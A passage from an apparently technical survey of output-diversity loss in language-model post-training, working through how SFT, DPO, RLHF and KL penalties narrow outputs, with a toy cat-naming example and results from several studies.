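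Kirk and colleagues found a small drop in diversity across posts in LLaMA-7B, which they consider the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-$n$ used the same reward model without such a drop on the measures of wording and meaning, so they conclude that the reward model alone can't have caused it. But best-of-$n$ changes the model's output much less. Choosing the best of 16 samples limits the KL divergence from the sampling distribution to about 1.8, and PPO has no such limit. A fair test of PPO would compare the two at the same divergence.

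RLHF's summaries were better than the SFT model's but less varied. GPT-4 preferred them to human-written references more often than it preferred the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had seen in training. Performance fell by about the same amount for all the methods between posts and news. RLHF's advantage over SFT grew on a harder, unfamiliar test using instructions with several connected steps. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, although they found the growing advantage in instruction following and the loss of diversity in summarisation. They saw no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long answers.

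Developers can't assume that a stronger KL penalty will restore variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$, the summaries became less varied and generally worse, though Sun and colleagues later got the opposite result with Gemma-2B. The exact optimum approaches the SFT model as $\beta$ grows, so Kirk and colleagues' result probably reflects how their runs trained rather than the objective itself.

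### From one training stage to the next

Kirk and colleagues started from the SFT model, so their results can't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at every step of a typical pipeline in a controlled set-up. They separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently. So the stage that lowers token entropy most may not be the one that most reduces variety in finished outputs.

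By 2026, different studies had blamed the reward step, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suspected that the data mattered as well as the method. They used Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after every training stage, along with the data. Three lines of models descend from the same base model:

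- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from the Think model after SFT. It had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written-out reasoning, and then its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

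The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards with no KL penalty, so DPO is the only stage that trained on preferences. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to fiction, and removed the reasoning before comparing answers. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
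|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model. In this line, a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had narrowed the model, and the second round started from a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round therefore raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%.

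DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs have narrowed, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to its usual answer, which leaves DPO little to change. Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety on most tasks in Think but reduced it a little further in Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct.

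Both lines ended up at about the same level of diversity. Averaged over tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and on GSM8K it was only 1.3 for 16 answers. Wording, however, often became more varied. On a fiction task, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a count of distinct phrases would have shown a large gain in diversity.

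Reasoning before answering did not cause the similarity between answers. Making the Think models answer directly reduced accuracy by 8% to 32% on most of the checkable tasks, but the answers remained almost exactly as similar as before.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, so reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, but the quality of their answers was much lower. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The type of reward also made some difference to variety. Models trained to follow instructions kept 99% on average, and models trained to pass code tests kept 88%.

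The study is strong evidence that SFT can be the most damaging stage, but weaker evidence about why. Think and Instruct differ in their number of sources, starting model and use of reasoning, and no experiment changed the number of sources alone. All the models come from one family. The base model's diversity is also an inflated baseline, because some of it consists of failed attempts at the task. None of the three lines went through classic RLHF with a learned reward model, so the small changes at the reinforcement learning stage don't contradict the large ones Kirk and colleagues measured with PPO.

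### Why supervised fine-tuning can narrow or widen a model

A model that learns well from supervised fine-tuning should end up about as varied as its training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two responses to the same prompt are identical. For the cat-naming policy, this is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, about the same as for two equally likely names. If $p$ is the distribution that the data come from and $q$ is the model, then

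$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

If a model is within a divergence of 0.01 of the data source, their collision probabilities can therefore differ by at most 0.1. Supervised training reduces this divergence, which is measured from the data to the model. The divergence in RLHF's penalty is measured in the opposite direction.

In a test of four small instruction-tuned models, three initially repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did when answering social surveys. After SFT on enough human answers, this ratio was close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. On programming problems, the initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved both the low and high ones towards 1.

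*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources can reduce the collapse of a model's output distribution. The Olmo results fit this finding well, because two related teachers produce a narrow range of answers, and a student that imitates them faithfully will produce a narrow range too.

The theorem is about the source of the data, but a training set is only a sample from that source. A model that memorises the sample can end up with much lower entropy than the source. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 passes through the data and for 32. Token entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The longer training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt only from 15.2% to 15.8%, and it lowered the share solved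 in at least one of several attempts from 30.5% to 27.0%. Subsequent reinforcement learning also improved the 32-pass model less than the 2-pass model. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also reports that success at the first attempt rises during SFT while success over many attempts falls, and that reinforcement learning does not reverse the fall.

A different approach is to preserve the base model's variety through SFT. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, from Apple, adds descriptions of their meaning to pre-training documents and has the model sample a varied description before it writes. Models trained this way showed one-sixth as much diversity collapse as models trained with ordinary SFT.

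### How varied are deployed models?

Companies rarely release checkpoints from each training stage, so studies of commercial models can measure how diverse the final model's outputs are, but not how much each stage changed that diversity.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, collected 1,100 requests that should have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took ten answers to each request from each of 20 models. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names did not count as different. They applied this rule with a classifier, whose labels matched human labels 79% of the time. A second score, utility, measures the quality of the answers but gives no credit for repeats.

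| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Eight of the researchers wrote answers to a subset of 100 prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though all eight worked or studied at one university. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones, but variety alone is a poor goal. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers but had one of the lower utility scores, because many of its answers were bad.

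*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found only a weak negative correlation (−0.32) between models' NoveltyBench scores and their scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, so more capable models do not always produce less varied output.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether different models resemble each other, using 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

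These numbers look less extreme beside a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original answers to measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is real, at two to three times the baseline, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

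The original data do not support the two groups of metaphors either. 90% of answers compared time to a river, only 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used various rarer images. Rivers are also among the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither study has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

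The basic measurement holds for newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within each of 15 recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this change was not statistically significant. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot repair the loss, but the only such change they tested was turning off the reasoning.

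*The One-Word Census* (2026) scores 105 models on how surprising their one-word answers are, given the other models' answers. An answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2. Leading American models averaged 1.54 bits and small open models 2.33. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and the GPT-6 models scored between 1.37 and 1.60. Most of the unusual models became more like the rest when they gave only their most probable answer. They seem to favour the same answers as the others but give them less consistently.

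### What users lose, and where less variety helps

Many techniques improve a model's accuracy by sampling several answers and choosing among them, which works only if the answers differ. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think already solved 93% of the problems and had little room to improve. In a more informative comparison, two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, and voting added 15 points for the one whose correct answers were more varied and 7 for the other.

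A model whose attempts vary more can overtake one that does better on the first attempt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

Using several models does not fully restore the lost diversity, because different models tend to produce similar ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 models for research hypotheses and found that hypotheses from different models were nearly as alike as those from a single model.

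Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so losing it does no harm. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so almost all of it came from the removal of wrong programs. On mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions 83% did, so on these tasks the models had also stopped producing good alternatives.

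Consistency is useful only when the most common answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every Olmo model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. On questions of value, which have no correct answer, Think lost 78% of its variety, which raises the separate problem of whose opinions the model still expresses.

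Fiction shows the trade-off between quality and variety most clearly. The Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in Think and Instruct, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge compares only two stories at a time, so its choices can't take into account how similar the winning stories are across comparisons. RLHF preference data come from the same kind of comparison.

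## The distribution that the RLHF objective asks for

The optimal policy under the RLHF objective may give nearly the same answer every time. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that without a KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, the optimum can be more varied than the reference model or almost deterministic, depending on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference model.

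### How the KL coefficient sets diversity

Suppose the cat-naming model's rewards are now 0 for "Luna", 1 for "Felix" and 1.2 for "Biscuit". The last column gives the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective number of answers.

| Policy | "Luna" | "Felix" | "Biscuit" | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 34% | 47% | 19% | 2.8 |
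| Optimum at $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.7% | 52% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.01% | 29% | 71% | 1.8 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ | under 0.01% | 5% | 95% | 1.2 |

At $\beta = 1$, the optimum is more varied than the reference model because it gives the most common answer less probability. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly eliminates "Felix", although people like it almost as much as "Biscuit".

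GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the optimum by comparing two responses at a time, which removes the normaliser:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 points higher, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring response $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely as the other.

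The formula also gives the $\beta$ below which a better but rarer answer is more likely than a worse but more common one. For "Biscuit" and "Felix" this is $0.2/\log 3 \approx 0.18$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation with two good answers, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The predicted switch was at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

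*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that a response keeps a nonzero probability if the reference model gives it one. That probability can be very small. At $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the probability of "Luna" is about two in ten billion.

### When the good answers score the same

Now suppose "Felix" and "Biscuit" both earn 1 point. The second term of the formula is zero, so "Felix" stays three times as likely as "Biscuit" whatever $\beta$ is. A very small $\beta$ removes "Luna" and leaves a 75/25 split between the other two. Equal rewards are standard in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1, so the objective never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

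Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, had proved a special case of this, in which several choices are equally good and one is bad. Under REINFORCE with a KL penalty, the good choices end up in their original proportions. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already removed most of the variety, reinforcement learning with equal rewards therefore does not restore it. Their remedy is to change the starting point by averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint. The averaged models were more accurate on the first attempt than the late checkpoint and solved more problems over many attempts than the early one. GRPO also improved them more steadily than it improved the late checkpoint.

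An entropy bonus does change the proportions. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ and an entropy coefficient $\eta$, the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right).$$

If the two coefficients are equal, the ratio of "Felix" to "Biscuit" falls from 3 to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Without a KL penalty, the reference model drops out of the formula, and fluent text has no advantage over gibberish that the reward model scores equally well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, at a learning rate that suited KL-penalised training, every model trained with only an entropy bonus quickly over-optimised, whatever the bonus's coefficient. It also reports that the KL coefficient reliably controlled over-optimisation.

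### Forward and reverse KL

RLHF's penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called the reverse KL divergence, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is called the forward KL divergence. Textbooks describe the reverse form as mode-seeking and the forward form as mass-covering. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve on one peak, and minimising the forward divergence stretches it over both.

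Several researchers blame loss of diversity on this property. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as key to the problem but neglected, and recommends alternatives to reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's narrowing to mode-seeking.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the illustration depends on the bell curve, which can't have two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks, so if it fits a target perfectly, it makes no difference which divergence measured the fit. In RLHF, the choice of penalty instead changes the target. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

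$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2, the two penalties compare as follows:

| Penalty | "Luna" | "Felix" | "Biscuit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.01% | 29% | 71% |
| Forward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 5% | 14% | 81% |
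| Reverse, $\beta = 0.05$ | under 0.01% | 5% | 95% |
| Forward, $\beta = 0.05$ | 2% | 7% | 90% |

Both penalties concentrate the policy on "Biscuit", and at $\beta = 0.1$ the forward penalty does so more, even though it is supposed to be mass-covering. It preserves probability on "Luna", the worst of the three answers. With equal rewards, the forward penalty also leaves the ratio of "Felix" to "Biscuit" at 3 to 1.

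A forward KL penalty could still help during training, for a reason unrelated to the optimum. Its gradient is an average over the reference model's responses, so it keeps raising the probability of responses that the policy has stopped producing. A reverse KL penalty is estimated from the policy's own samples, so it can't act on a response that never appears in them. This may be why other divergences help in some experiments, even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the target distribution.

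### Changing the target with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues' own method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good answer the reward

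$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor is "Felix", and the reward for "Biscuit" becomes $1 + 0.1\log 3 \approx 1.11$. The new optimum gives each name 50%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the split is the same, so the variety among good answers no longer depends on $\beta$.

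It depends on the threshold instead. If $\tau$ is 1.1, "Felix" no longer counts as good, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum goes back to 71% "Biscuit". MARA also treats everything above the threshold as equally good, including the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier example, the reward model gave 5 points to a useless paragraph praising the cat. With a threshold of 2, MARA would raise the paragraph's share from 4% to 36% at $\beta = 1$, but lower it from 99.8% to 49% at $\beta = 0.25$.

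In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer. In many of the MARA runs, the answers split almost evenly between 1 and 2, and the model learned the format just as well.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a learned reward model, which is closer to RLHF. They tested it on NoveltyBench prompts and scored its answers with a second reward model:

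| Model | Training reward | Second model's reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

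MARA with forward KL scored best on the second reward model, wording and the number of different answers. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead there could be due to chance. Neither version recovered the variety of meaning lost in training. The experiment is also a weak test of whether a method can fix collapse, because GRPO and RLOO hardly reduced the number of different answers.

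In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, while the standard method, REINVENT, found 6,569. But MARA found fewer well-separated groups of molecules, 59 compared with REINVENT's 67.

### Blaming expected reward itself

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise, because common outcomes get larger updates than rare ones.

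Their main theorem describes a policy that stores one adjustable score per outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, so while that advantage is positive, the more common one pulls ahead. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for the three names, the equation can be solved exactly:

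| "Luna" | "Felix" | "Biscuit" | Ratio of "Felix" to "Biscuit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |

By the time the policy has learned to avoid "Luna", it has also almost stopped producing "Biscuit", although nothing in the reward favors this.

The calculation supports the mechanism but not the claim that the objective causes the collapse. Once "Luna" is gone, every mixture of "Felix" and "Biscuit" earns 1 point. Another update rule would change their probabilities differently under the same objective. REBEL's update, for example, multiplies each probability by $\exp(\eta r)$ if every regression succeeds, which would keep the ratio of their probabilities at 3. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes the log-ratio as changing in line with the difference in rewards, which matches an update like REBEL's but not the paper's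 own theorem.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) attributes the collapse to the training process. With equal rewards and no KL penalty, all mixtures of correct answers score equally under the objective, but training leads to a narrow one. In a simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one even when all three started with equal probability. The exact equation predicts that the ratios between equal probabilities won't change, so chance differences between samples must have started the collapse.

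Such a collapse is hard to reverse. If a correct answer's probability has fallen to 1% and GRPO samples eight responses per prompt, the answer appears in fewer than 8% of groups. In the other groups it gets no reward, and its probability can keep shrinking as the probabilities of other answers grow.

Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the penalty raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

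A KL penalty also changes the theorem's conclusion. With the penalty, each advantage includes the term $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which grows as an answer becomes rarer than it was under the reference model, so the drift stops at $\pi^*$. Sinha and colleagues, however, describe the penalty as only softening the collapse. Dang and colleagues proved convergence to $\pi^*$ for REINFORCE with the penalty, and they too found that the policy settles on one of the good choices without it.

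### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues correct for popularity by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, $\tilde r = r/p$. Under exact training, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 1 for "Felix", 1.2 for "Biscuit" and 0 for the third outcome, "Felix" gets 45% and "Biscuit" 55%. In practice, IPS-GRPO estimates each probability by the outcome's share of the sampled group and sets a minimum for this estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous weights.

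They trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions and measured the share of these the model could produce. The share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with their method on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. The GRPO baseline included a KL penalty. Their method is also sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the share ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the minimum probability, so the 44% above comes from the best combination.

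The method would be hard to apply to RLHF. The Bradley-Terry model determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and probabilities proportional to reward depend on that constant. Adding 5 points to all three rewards, for example, moves the scaled target to 29% "Luna", 35% "Felix" and 36% "Biscuit". Many reward models also give negative scores, which can't be proportional to probabilities.

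Scaling has no effect on long responses unless the answers are first sorted by meaning, because no two 200-word answers in a group will be identical and so each has the same estimated probability. Sinha and colleagues also note that the method doesn't directly apply to PPO with a learned critic.

They also tested IPS-GRPO on drug design, using tasks with the same names as GX-Chen and colleagues' tasks. On the harder task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found about 1, whereas REINVENT found 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs. The two groups used different target proteins, reward formulas and budgets, so the results can't show whether MARA or inverse probability scaling works better.

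TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had earlier suspected the update rule in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They proposed a different advantage formula, under which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed distance from its starting point. Their neural-network policy did not collapse with this formula, but what it converged to was unclear.

### Do real runs reach the target?

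When good answers earn equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula implies that a fully trained policy keeps the answers' relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, whereas Sinha and colleagues expect one answer to dominate.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 favours the second prediction. Both numbers earned 1 point, so the optimum had the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the model before training. Unless that model almost never chose one of them, the runs that collapsed did not reach the optimum. Most of them settled on 1, which the original model preferred. Any run that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because with equal rewards the less likely answer remains less likely there. MARA may have succeeded in this test partly because its extra reward for rare answers counteracts the drift during training as well as moving the optimum.

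*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that $\pi^*$ also has the smallest KL divergence of all policies that reach its average reward. This allows a more general check, because a run has not reached the optimum for any $\beta$ if another method gets a higher reward at the same divergence.

Ordinary PPO-based RLHF fails this check. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tests a method that spreads the reward model's final score over the tokens of a response. At almost every divergence, the method earned more reward than ordinary RLHF, whose policy first drifted too far and then moved partway back. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

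*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives less direct evidence. Its algorithm did about as well as PPO on the RLHF objective, but a language model judge often preferred its responses to PPO's. The objective has a unique optimum, so this preference suggests that at least one of the two policies had not reached it.

Korbak and colleagues mention an Anthropic result in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and they list it as something their Bayesian view does not explain. Optimal policies can produce the same pattern. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policies for different $\beta$ gain exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in average reward at divergence $K$. But a run could follow a square-root curve with a lower slope without being optimal at any point, so the shape of the curve is not enough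 to show that the run is optimal.

Developers often don't intend to reach the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook-style guide, describes much RLHF training research as a question of how to spend a "KL budget". The policy a run has reached when the budget runs out depends on the update rule. Under an update like REBEL's, stopping early is equivalent to choosing a larger $\beta$, so GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis still applies.

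An ordinary policy gradient run that stops before converging can be narrow in a way that the optimal policy never is, whatever the $\beta$. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2 again and no KL penalty, "Felix" gains on "Biscuit" at first because the policy samples it three times as often. "Felix" reaches almost 80% while "Biscuit" is still at about 15%, and "Biscuit" overtakes it only much later. A developer who stopped at the peak would have a policy that mostly gives the second-best answer. In the optimal policy, "Felix" never exceeds 59%, which it reaches at $\beta \approx 0.35$.

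Real runs can also end well before the limit that Sinha and colleagues analyse, where collapse may be inevitable. The Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues studied had no KL penalty during reinforcement learning, yet those that went straight from the base model to this stage kept 93% of their variety.

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. The optimum explains why a small $\beta$ is dangerous when rewards differ, as they almost always do with a learned reward model, and why training longer won't restore variety. The drift towards common answers better explains collapse among equally rewarded ones. It could also help explain why Kirk and colleagues got less varied summaries with a stronger KL penalty, which contradicts what the optimum predicts. Nobody has tested this. A simple check is to compare the proportions of equally rewarded answers before and after training. If they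 have changed, the optimum can't be the explanation.

### Is collapse onto a good answer a fault?

Korbak and colleagues argue that even with a perfect reward, a language model should remain a distribution over responses rather than always write the single best one. They consider reinforcement learning the wrong framework for fine-tuning because it treats the model as a policy for choosing the best action.

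They support this by observing that reward maximisation without a KL penalty makes text degenerate, whereas some methods that fit a target distribution without maximising reward work well. One such target excludes certain outputs. If a chatbot must never swear, the target gives zero probability to responses with swear words and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. The model then obeys the rule without losing variety among the permitted responses.

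They accept that a user may want only the best translation or summary, but even then they see two practical reasons to keep the distribution. A model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, and the most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

Critics reply that the best action is usually not random. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze gains nothing from a model that sometimes gives the third-shortest. If variety is valuable, they argue, it belongs in the reward, because closeness to the reference model is an indirect way to get it. The 3-to-1 ratio of "Felix" to "Biscuit", for example, comes from the model's training text, and nobody decided that it was right.

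Rewarding variety means scoring sets of responses. Suppose a user asks for a name twice, and "Felix" is worth 1 point and "Biscuit" 1.2, but a repeated name adds nothing. A policy that always answers "Biscuit" earns 1.2 points. The best policy for independent draws answers "Biscuit" 55% of the time and "Felix" 45%, and earns about 1.65 points on average. This policy stays varied without a KL penalty. A model that can see its first answer can earn more by giving one name and then the other.

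The difficulty is deciding when two responses count as different. A program can compare names or numerical answers, but the reward would need a learned model of similarity for stories and advice. A policy trained against that model could learn to exploit its errors, much as policies do with reward models.

The critics value the KL penalty for other reasons: it keeps the policy exploring and slows its drift away from responses that the reward model can score reliably. Defenders of Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model will never be good enough to trust alone, so what the reference model has learned about how people write and reason should also count as evidence. On that view, the right $\beta$ depends on how reliable the reward model is. That is separate from how much variety users want, so one coefficient can't be set correctly for both.

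## What the objective does with divided preferences

When people disagree, the RLHF objective can turn a modest majority into near-unanimous output. Suppose the cat-naming model starts out answering "Luna" and "Felix" half the time each, and 60% of people prefer "Luna". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person prefers "Luna" are $e^{r_1 - r_2}$, so a 60/40 split means that "Luna" leads by $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ points. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The reference probabilities are equal here and cancel, which leaves

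$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{Luna})}{\pi^*(\text{Felix})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\log 1.5}{\beta}\right) = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the policy answers "Luna" 60% of the time, the same as the share of people who prefer it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of "Luna" are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives that answer 98% of the time.

| People who prefer "Luna" | Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.01$ |
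|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general version of this result, which also holds for DPO. They note that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and argue that RLHF would therefore settle on one of two synonyms even if people only slightly preferred it. That is true at 0.01, where a 51% majority becomes 98%, but much less so at 0.1.

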